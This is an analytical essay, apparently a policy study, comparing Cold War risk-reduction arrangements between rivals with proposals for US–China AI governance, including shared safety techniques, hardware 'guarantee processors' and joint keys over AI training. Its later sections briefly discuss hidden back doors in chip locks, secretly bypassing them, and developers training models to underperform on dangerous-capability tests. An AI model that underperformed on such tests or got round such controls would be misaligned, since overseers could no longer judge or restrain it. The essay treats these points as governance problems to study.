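| RAMOS satellites, 1990s–2004 | Later | Some | No | The engineers did; the Pentagon lost interest | Cancelled |

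All three proposals with delayed benefits failed, but four of the other thirteen failed too, so delay was not the only problem. Disclosure accounts for slightly more of the failures. Five of the six arrangements that required little disclosure worked, compared with three of the five that required some and one of the five that required a lot. A veto can't explain why proposals between rivals failed, because none of them offered one.

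Whether both governments wanted an arrangement predicts its outcome almost perfectly, because either could refuse to take part. It is more useful to ask why a government did or didn't want one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, blames hostile aims, arguing that a rival won't limit the weapons it needs for its political goals. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, also thinks people should ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce a deal.

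Hostility may well explain Stalin's refusal in 1946, but it explains the other cases poorly. The two governments agreed on the hot line eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, yet failed to open the Moscow warning centre when relations were much better. A shared safeguard also takes no weapons away, so even a hostile government can find it useful.

### Liability in other American projects in Russia

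The warning centre failed even though it needed little disclosure and would have brought benefits as soon as it opened. Officials blamed unsettled questions of tax and liability. Other American projects in Russia faced the same liability question, and their history helps to show whether legal problems stopped the centre or the governments cared too little to resolve them.

At first Russia accepted very one-sided terms. In 1992 it signed an agreement on Cooperative Threat Reduction, an American programme to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. *Liability and Western Nonproliferation Assistance to Russia* (Brubaker and Spector, 2003) explains that Russia gave up most claims against the American government and its contractors and took responsibility for claims by anyone else, even for deliberate harm. The work went ahead, and by June 2004 American programmes had deactivated 6,312 nuclear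 warheads, according to figures that Senator Richard Lugar gave in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Sea Island and Beyond* (2004).

Russia resisted these terms in later agreements and usually won changes. Washington's attempt to return to them blocked a much larger project, in which each country had agreed in 2000 to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs.

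American officials had some reason to be cautious, because helping could be riskier than doing nothing. Brubaker and Spector imagine an accident at a Russian reactor that does $50 million of damage on American territory. If the United States had never helped the reactor, it would lose only that amount. If it had supplied safety equipment, it might be liable for the damage everywhere, which could run to many billions.

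However, Washington also wanted protection from claims over sabotage by its own personnel, and Russia refused. The Arms Control Association's *Abraham Announces Nuclear Initiative* reported that John Bolton, the State Department official responsible, told senators in June 2004 that the question was whether to accept less protection than Americans had had for 12 years. Senator Pete Domenici, who had obtained the first $200 million for the plutonium programme, told the same hearing he was amazed that the two countries' leaders could not resolve the issue. Arms Control Wonk's *Progess on CTR With Bolton Out the Door?* (2005) quoted a news report that many of the companies Washington said it was protecting also wanted a quick settlement.

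The dispute ended soon after the officials involved changed. Condoleezza Rice became secretary of state in early 2005, Bolton left the department, and negotiators reached a deal in principle on 8 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *Plutonium Disposition Accord Reached*. In Defense News' *Small Steps Toward Nuclear Control*, Harvard political scientist Graham Allison credited months of intense work by Rice's team. Arms Control Wonk had already identified Bolton as the obstacle. On either account, a determined official could probably have ended the dispute sooner.

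The two governments signed the resulting *Protocol to the Agreement* in September 2006. Under it, Russia would bring no claims against the American government, its contractors or their staff. If Russia believed one of these people had done harm on purpose, it would notify Washington, and the two sides would have 90 days to reach an understanding. If they failed, only that person would lose the protection.

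This history makes it harder to blame the law for the failure of the warning centre. Brubaker and Spector thought the liability impasse would be easy to resolve if only a few million dollars were at stake, and the centre contained no nuclear material. The 2006 protocol also protected contractors and subcontractors "at any level", which was more than the Americans wanted for the centre in the 2008 legal talks. Russia could grant such protection for a project it valued, though its parliament had not yet approved the protocol.

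The centre's own agreement, as published by the White House, also set out a procedure for deadlocks. Any question that the joint commission could not decide within 30 days was to go to the two governments. In 1998 both governments had also joined the International Space Station agreement, in which the partner states waived claims against one another, according to the text published by JAXA, the Japanese space agency.

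But liability can be a real obstacle. General Electric withdrew from a project to build reactors in North Korea because it could not get the liability protection it wanted. According to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, the United States signed a multinational agreement on cleaning up nuclear waste in Russia but refused to sign the part on liability. Washington's legal position was therefore not just an excuse invented for the warning centre.

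Most likely, the legal dispute caused the early delay and low priority prolonged it. In 2005 the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Near Liability Accord* suggested that a plutonium settlement could restart work on the centre. The two governments reached that settlement, but the centre still did not open. It had no advocate comparable to Domenici, and no secretary of state is known to have taken it up as Rice's team took up the plutonium dispute.

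Settling liability might not have saved the centre for long. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), Russia suspended the plutonium deal in 2016, largely because the United States had changed its disposal method without Russian consent, and formally ended it in October 2025. The panel considers that the deal was never in force because Russia never published the law ratifying it, although the American treaty series lists it as entering into force in July 2011.

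Government records could show how hard officials tried to settle the dispute. The Clinton Library holds about 3,564 pages on the warning centre, but most are closed for national security reasons, and the files stop in January 2001, before most of the delay. The records of Bush's National Security Council and the Russian finance ministry would be more useful. If a president or minister ordered a settlement and the lawyers still failed to reach one, the law was the main obstacle. If nobody gave such an order, the dispute mostly reflected indifference.

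### What inspectors see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) turns the fear of exposing secrets into a formal theory. Two states could save money by agreeing on the result of an arms race in advance. The usual explanation for why they don't is the fear of secret cheating, but a state could relieve that fear by admitting enough inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to admit them because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting.

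A deal therefore needs inspections thorough enough to deter cheating. But they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it learns to attack or to build weapons of its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state can spend 1 on a secret attempt to build a banned weapon, which has a 10% chance of success. Success is worth 60. The state loses the rewards of the deal, worth 20, if inspectors catch the attempt or if it succeeds, because a finished weapon soon becomes known. Cheating brings an average gain of

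0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5,

so the chance of losing the deal must be at least 25%, since a quarter of 20 is 5. Success accounts for 10 percentage points of this. To supply the other 15, inspectors must catch at least one in six of the attempts that fail.

If the chance of success is 20%, the average gain from cheating rises to 11, and inspectors must catch about 44% of the failed attempts, so they will need to see more places. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access to catch 30%, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, even if both want a deal.

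Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several periods. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. British officials opposed such inspections partly because they would expose what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Iraq had no banned weapons in the years before the 2003 war, yet it obstructed inspectors because the office that had hidden its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein's life. The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles avoided the problem by using a factory sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

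The theory is about limits on weapons, so applying it to shared safeguards stretches it. It fits Open Skies very well, since Moscow refused the flights when they would have exposed new targets and accepted them once satellites had already exposed those targets. It also fits the strict limits on visitors in the Joint Verification Experiment and Pakistan's fear of a back door in American locks.

This explanation fits Reagan's offer to share missile defences less well. Reagan was willing to open American laboratories and tests to Soviet visitors, so a lack of inspection was not the main problem. One of Coe and Vaynman's results is that perfect monitoring makes a deal possible, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspection exposes nothing else and cheating leaves the victim no weaker than it would have been without a deal. Under Reagan's plan, the Soviet Union would have destroyed its missiles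 before the Americans shared anything, so a broken promise could have left it much weaker than having no deal.

The explanations based on secrecy and disbelief overlap even within the theory. A state guards its secrets because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit them, which is a commitment problem. But no inspection can show what a later government will decide.

The best test is to look at proposals that faced only one of the two problems, secrecy or delay. Open Skies in 1955 offered immediate benefits but required extensive disclosure, and Moscow refused it, so secrecy could defeat a proposal even when delay was not a problem. The talks between Russia and NATO from 2010 to 2013 were nearly the opposite case. Russia wanted a binding promise about future interceptors, which need not have revealed much, and the talks still failed. But Russia may not have wanted a deal on any realistic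 terms.

On this evidence, secrecy defeated more proposals than disbelief did, but disbelief better explains why the Soviet Union refused the most ambitious one. The Baruch Plan had both problems. The advice Stalin received in 1946 would help to separate them if it showed whether his officials objected more to foreign inspectors or to the order of the plan's steps. Soviet papers on whether Gorbachev would have accepted joint development would be useful for 1986.

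The warning centre agreement didn't require either side to say which satellite or radar had seen a launch, but the centre might still have revealed gaps in Russia's coverage. Russia would have had to report the American launches it detected, so if the United States launched a missile and the Russians reported nothing, the Americans could have inferred that Russia had missed it. British officials had worried about exposing the same kind of weakness. But the Americans already knew about many of the gaps, and Russian diplomats kept negotiating, so the theory probably doesn't explain why the centre failed.

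### What a shared room added

Separate centres could handle routine notices without a joint staff, and the joint crew in Colorado never faced a false alarm. But working together can also change what a government is willing to permit, and linked machines are much less likely to do that. The Arms Control Association's *Consolidating Threat Reduction* describes how General Yevgeny Maslin, who was responsible for most of Russia's stored nuclear weapons, came to trust the Americans helping to protect them and told others so. His support helped overcome the presumed objections of the Russian security service, even after news broke that American intelligence had used UN inspections in Iraq. But Maslin came to trust the Americans by working with them on a practical problem. Officers who spend quiet shifts watching for missiles might not develop the same trust, or be able to pass it on to their superiors.

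Joint staffing also brought problems that separate centres avoided. The disputes over tax and liability arose largely because the Americans had to help build and equip an office in another country. A government that runs a centre in its own capital, with its own staff, has little reason to negotiate over tax or liability. The fourth explanation for the centre's failure depends partly on the third, because it was hard to justify settling the legal questions if a shared building added little.

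The most useful records would cover the calls Russian officers in Colorado made to Moscow and what their superiors did with the information. Researchers could also run an experiment in which retired officers from rival states respond to the same simulated alarms, some in a shared room and others over a message link. Some of the alarms would have to represent real attacks, because otherwise a joint crew that dismissed every warning would get a perfect score.

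### The limits of sixteen cases

The pattern in the table is weaker than it looks. If disclosure made no difference to success, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the table about one time in fifteen among the eleven cases that required either little disclosure or a lot.

That figure also depends on debatable entries, and changing one can make the evidence look either suggestive or strong. If the Open Skies Treaty is classed as requiring a lot of disclosure rather than some, the chance rises to about one in eight. If only the Moscow warning centre's entry changes, from "little" to "a lot", because Russia's silences would have revealed gaps, the chance falls to one in 77.

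The cases are also not a random sample, because most of them are well known for a president's speech, a collapsed negotiation or a crisis that followed. It is easier to overlook modest arrangements that ran quietly and ideas that officials dropped before the other side heard of them. McDonnell tried to reduce this problem by listing the significant American attempts at nuclear cooperation with rivals, then choosing a failure, a success and a mixed case. The mixed case was a pause in nuclear testing that lasted almost three years before the Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961. But his list includes only attempts that involved the United States.

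American archives are also much more open than Soviet and Russian ones. They record the arguments among Reagan's officials about what sharing meant, while historians often have to infer Soviet decisions from speeches, memoirs and the American record of meetings. This makes American policy look divided and Soviet policy look more deliberate than it may have been. Coe and Vaynman have the same difficulty. They use a secret CIA report from 1951 to show that the Americans saw the danger of inspections early on, but a public proposal from 1959 to show that the Soviets did.

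Better archives would still not show how many accidents an arrangement prevented. Some of the arrangements that worked may have made little difference to safety. The Moscow centre, which never opened, might have helped in an emergency.

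## What the record implies for giving a rival a key to AI compute

Writers on AI cite permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent both for the United States sharing AI safety techniques with China and for a joint key to AI compute. Sharing techniques would help China control its own AI better, while a joint key would let each country block training runs by the other's companies. American officials told Moscow about coded locks in the early 1960s, so PALs are a fair precedent for sharing a technique. They are not a precedent for giving a rival a key, because Soviet leaders never held a code for an American weapon.

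### Sharing safety techniques with a rival

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, makes a cautious case for sharing, since the United States might again benefit from making a competitor safer. But many techniques that make AI safer also make it more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly, and it can make a model respect freedom or repeat Communist Party doctrine. A test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks can also be used to train it for them. Even research on how models work internally, done mainly for safety, has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers because they cannot freely buy the best American chips.

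A PAL doesn't increase a weapon's range or explosive power, but a government may keep more weapons ready because of it. RAND worries about a similar effect with AI. If Chinese systems became easier to control, China might put them into weapons or important infrastructure sooner, while they were still unreliable.

RAND partly agrees with the objection that China's skilled researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. It also recommends talking to Chinese experts now, because it credits earlier contact between experts for the American success in sharing PALs with the Soviet Union. That explanation fits the exchange with Russia in the 1990s better than the sharing in 1962, when, according to Ding, the lock was simple enough to share without such contact.

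Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four kinds of joint work. They considered whether each would make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or let someone plant a back door. Written protocols and research on verification (ways to prove a claim about an AI system) seemed the most suitable. Shared infrastructure and tests of what models can do seemed harder but still possible.

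Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. RAND likewise prefers topics such as risk management and incident reporting. It notes that all three of China's existing regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, so the United States could learn something in return. Learning on both sides also helped the warhead safety exchange with Russia.

Verification can be safe because it confirms a claim a developer has already made, such as how much computing power went into a model, and need not reveal much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which limited how much detail cameras on observation flights could record. By contrast, a good test of a model's abilities may include techniques for getting its best performance. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step improved its results on many tasks, and some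 developers later built that instruction into their products.

However, verification tasks vary widely in difficulty. Two governments could agree on what to report after an AI accident without their engineers meeting. If they wanted chips that proved how a company was using them, they would have to discuss how the chips worked and how someone might cheat. Those details would be closer to the complex locks that Washington did not share with China or Pakistan. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner could hide a weakness in a jointly developed verification method and use it later to fake compliance. They suggest developing such methods in public and paying people to find flaws.

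### How a joint key would work

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposed that several parties approve large training runs, and Ansari reports a similar proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail how the hardware might work. They would enclose each AI chip in a sealed case with a small "guarantee processor" that controls everything going into and out of the chip. If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

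Many details are still open, but approval could work roughly like this:

1. The governments agree on a size above which a training run needs approval. Each creates a secret key for signing requests and a public key for checking its signatures. The manufacturer puts the public keys into every guarantee processor.
2. A company that wants to train a larger model sends each government a request that identifies the run, the chips and the maximum amount of computation.
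3. Each government studies the request and, if it approves, signs it with its secret key. Nobody can forge the signature without that key, and any later change to the request makes the signature invalid.
4. The guarantee processors check the signatures. If enough of them are valid, the chips can start, and the processors count the computation as it proceeds.
5. The permission expires after a set time. The chips then stop unless the governments have signed a renewal.

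Petrie and colleagues point out that a company controls which messages reach its own chips and could block an order to stop. It would gain nothing by blocking a renewal, which gives the last step an advantage over a stop button, though it may seem clumsier. However, a government can stop a run by not answering, whether because it objects or because an official is away. Ansari lists an unresponsive keyholder among the unsolved problems, along with how to choose the keyholders and manage the keys.

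Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a broad and a narrow veto. Under the broad veto, chips would need regular licensing to run at all, so each bloc could disable much of the other's AI compute. The narrow veto would cover only new large-scale uses of existing models and training runs that go beyond those models. Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use either veto often. The main purpose would be to give the country behind in AI leverage to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. The leading country would therefore give up more by accepting a joint key than it would if the key only prevented accidents.

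The governments would also need to agree on changes to the rules built into the chips. In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie propose, every keyholder must sign each new set of rules, which might last three months. If the keyholders cannot agree on the next set, a majority can extend the old one. Without that option, a single government could force concessions from the others by threatening to let the rules expire, which would stop all the chips.

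### How often keyholders would block a run

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the voting rule. Suppose each keyholder, deciding independently of the others, refuses 5% of legitimate requests, through error or excessive caution, and 80% of dangerous ones.

| Approvals needed | Legitimate runs blocked | Dangerous runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder's only | 5% | 80% |
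| Both of two | 9.75% | 96% |
| Two of three | about 0.7% | about 90% |
| All three | about 14% | about 99% |

If both of two keyholders must approve, a legitimate request succeeds only when neither refuses, which happens 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the time. If two of three must approve, two have to refuse the same request before it fails. There are three possible pairs, and all three keyholders might also refuse, so the chance is

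3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.

If both parties must approve each request, an industry making twenty legitimate requests a year would lose about two of them. If only two of three parties must approve, it would lose about one every seven years. The two-of-three rule would let a few more dangerous runs through, but many people would consider that a good trade.

Between rivals, though, refusals would not be independent. During a quarrel over Taiwan, one government might refuse every request. With two keyholders, if the other government responded in kind, all large training would stop in both countries. With three, the remaining two could still approve a run together, but they would block 9.75% of legitimate requests.

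If the third keyholder were an American ally, it and Washington could approve American runs over Chinese objections, and China's key would give Beijing little control. Moscow had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan's limits on its United Nations veto. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. The United States and China would therefore probably both have to approve each run, and a 5% refusal rate is optimistic for governments whose companies compete. If each independently refused 20% of legitimate requests, 36% would be blocked.

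### A veto over AI compared with a veto over missiles

No Cold War safety proposal between rivals gave one side a veto over the other's weapons, because that would have undermined deterrence. This objection applies much less to the narrow AI veto. A country that could not start a new training run would still have the models it had already trained, and all its other weapons. A large run takes weeks or months, so a refusal would leave time for argument or an appeal to national leaders, whereas Soviet and American leaders facing a missile attack would have had minutes. So someone could reasonably think a joint key more acceptable for AI than for missiles.

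The broad veto brings back the original problem. If the chips needed regular foreign approval to run at all, a rival could let the licences lapse during a crisis and shut down models that an army or a power grid depended on. Even the narrow veto could do serious harm over time if each new model brought a large military advantage. A government would then fear that repeated refusals would slowly leave it behind.

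At Reykjavik, Gorbachev demanded that missile defence work stay in laboratories for ten years, which is a closer parallel to an AI key than any lock is. Reagan refused, although most of his arms control advisers reportedly thought he could accept. An AI key would limit the leading country even less predictably, because its rival would decide case by case instead of agreeing to a fixed rule in advance.

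Experience with actual vetoes is also discouraging. The Allied Control Council for Germany broke down within three years, and the dual-key arrangement for Thor missiles worked between allies, not rivals.

### Promises, cheating and the order of steps

A joint key could help with the commitment problem that weakened Reagan's offer to share missile defences. With locks already inside the chips, a new government could not abandon the agreement just by changing its mind. Petrie and colleagues note that a country able to produce its own chips could still leave by making new ones without locks, but this would take time and might give its rival some warning.

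Getting the locks into the chips would be the hard part. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure and limit their own use, and another four years before enough of them are in service. Until then, most AI compute would have no lock. The country with more unlocked chips could keep training while its rival waited, much as the United States would have kept its bombs during the early stages of the Baruch Plan. The two governments could instead add locks gradually and in parallel, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they destroyed missiles under the 1987 treaty. But they would first have to agree on how many chips each already had.

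A secret flaw in the locks would be even more dangerous. If one government learned how to bypass its own locks, it could train whatever it liked while refusing every request from the other side, which would then be worse off than with no agreement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make binding rules unacceptable to important states.

They also built a simple model of when a government would keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first would win, breaking it is worse than keeping it when

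W × (1 − c) × q < 1.

With W at 1.5 and c at 10%, the agreement holds as long as q is below about 74%. If a government values winning at 2, that limit falls to about 56%, and a modest head start would make cheating attractive. A greater fear of catastrophe has the opposite effect. With W at 1.5 and c above one third, cheating would not pay even for a government that was certain to win if it avoided catastrophe. (The paper's separate formula would put this threshold at two thirds, but one third follows from the inequality.)

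The model helps show what the two sides would have to believe, but it provides little evidence of whether they believe it. Aarne and Petrie chose 10% partly based on a survey of AI researchers, and the officials deciding whether to cheat might think the danger is much smaller. The two governments might also disagree about who would win. If each expected to win, both might prefer the race.

### Secrets and back doors

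A foreign official who holds a key cannot judge a training run without learning something about it. A request that lists only the amount of computation reveals little, but the official cannot tell from it whether the model is for weather forecasts or cyberattacks. The official would then have to approve runs blindly or refuse many harmless ones. A full description might show a competitor how to build the same model.

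The guarantee processor might reduce this problem by proving a narrow claim without revealing other information. For example, it could show that a run used less than an agreed amount of computation without giving the exact figure. This would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. But Petrie and colleagues concede that it is still very hard to stop a developer from training a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The processor is therefore more promising for checking a run's size than its purpose.

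Pakistan feared a back door in American locks, and countries would have strong reason to fear one in locks on AI chips, because those locks would control equipment central to a country's economy and perhaps its defence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the locks together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would work only if the two processors produced the same result, so neither bloc could secretly permit a run that the rules forbade.

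A second processor from the other bloc would do less to protect against a secret way to stop the chips, though. If the device locks whenever the two processors' results differ, someone could use a hidden flaw in either one to make the results differ and shut the chip down. Pakistan feared something close to this.

Inspectors could also test a random sample of the finished devices. If they took apart one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one device from a tampered batch of 1,000. For a batch of 100, the chance falls to about 10%. An attacker would need many tampered chips to train a large model in secret, but Aarne and Petrie note that one might be enough to steal a model.

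Designing these locks would take a lot of tacit knowledge, so Ding's finding about trust between engineers is relevant. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more with each other than researchers from any other two countries do, so they have more contact to build on than the two countries' weapons laboratories had in 1994. But writing papers together is far easier than agreeing on security hardware, and a political scandal could end these contacts, as one did for the weapons laboratories in 1999.

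### Checking without a veto

In the 1980s, separate national centres replaced the idea of a joint crisis staff. Similarly, instead of sharing a key to AI compute, each country could check the other's training without being able to block it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes several ways to show that a group of chips is not taking part in a large training run. A data centre's operators could record every job it runs, and both sides could repeat a sample of those jobs at another centre they trusted. Or the operators could divide the chips into small groups with outside connections too slow for the groups to train one model together.

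Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on such checks would probably be more stable than one that the chips enforced. If one side cheated, the other could respond at once, because nothing would lock its own chips. The cheater would gain only a small lead, so it would have less reason to cheat.

The argument for a veto is that checks may reveal a violation too late. Both sides would also keep large amounts of unrestricted compute, so a breakdown could start a sudden race. A joint key would therefore be more valuable if a short violation could cause irreversible harm or give one side a permanent advantage. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find it particularly plausible that this could happen within hours, though they allowed that it might in future. If governments come to believe it can, the case for separate systems becomes weaker than it was for launch notices, where a day's warning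 was usually plenty.

### Private owners, civilian uses and fast change

Governments owned every Cold War system that the two sides discussed sharing, but private companies own much of the world's AI compute. The Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow needed fewer than a hundred people, yet tax and liability questions that its founders had postponed helped keep it from opening. A joint key to AI compute would raise much larger questions of this kind. If an idle data centre cost its owner $4 million a day, a keyholder who took 30 days to answer would cost the company $120 million. The company would want to know who would cover the loss, and neither government would be eager to pay for the other's delay.

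On the other hand, the two governments would find it hard to neglect a dispute worth so much money. AI companies would lobby both of them for clear rules, which nobody powerful did for the Moscow centre. Many of these companies, though, would probably lobby harder against having a joint key at all. The Cold War record suggests settling liability and compensation before signing, while leaders still care about the agreement.

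Civilian use also makes mistaken refusals more harmful. Nuclear weapons stay locked almost all the time, which costs nobody anything in peacetime. But companies train AI models as part of their ordinary business, and a blocked run might have produced a better medical tool. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares AI chips with the equipment that enriches uranium, since both are hard to make and can serve good or harmful ends. But it also notes that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable AI model, and that border guards can detect uranium's radiation.

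The comparison is weakest once training has finished. Someone who steals a trained model, unlike someone who steals a warhead, can make as many copies as they like. Running the model also takes far less compute than training it did. A key that controls only training would prevent neither the copying nor the use of a stolen model. Petrie and colleagues would add rules that keep large models on approved chips, but those rules would give the keyholders power over the use of AI as well as its development.

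AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons do. A limit on computation becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with the same amount. Ansari lists four ways around such limits: training an existing model further in amounts below the threshold, passing on the abilities of a larger model, enlarging a model after its first training, and using more computation when a model answers questions. Companies can also spread training over distant sites, and startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections.

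Keyholders would have to revise their rules often. American and Chinese officials might have to renegotiate every few months over technology that their own experts had only just begun to understand. This favours arrangements with few rules to update, such as a channel for reporting accidents.

Fast change could also make the two governments more willing to accept a key. The dangers of AI may become obvious to both within a few years, as the danger of slow messages did during the Cuban missile crisis. Petrie and colleagues think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless major states become convinced that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. They recommend starting the research early, because once states are convinced there might be too little time to design the locks and replace the chips.

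### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China have so far discussed only steps much more modest than a joint key. Their governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two sides discussed AI in their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

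Later that month Xi met President Trump in Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold a separate AI dialogue in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

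The channel resembles the hot line and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were among the most durable Cold War arrangements. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The nuclear centres worked well partly because their governments had settled both questions in advance.

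Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they would draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The news site BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safeguards for AI and said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it closely. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Each government could keep that promise without giving the other any control, but compliance would be very hard to check.

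They remained far apart on stronger rules. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place separately from the summit.

The dispute over chips is a more direct obstacle to a joint key. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides had not resolved it. Washington had tightened its limits on advanced AI chips for China shortly before the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits could strain relations. Petrie and colleagues hope export controls will encourage manufacturers to build verification into chips,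 because Washington wants to know where its chips go. Chinese officials could easily see this as a back door. They could also ask, as Gorbachev did about milk factories, why a government that won't sell them the chips would let them help decide how Americans use theirs.
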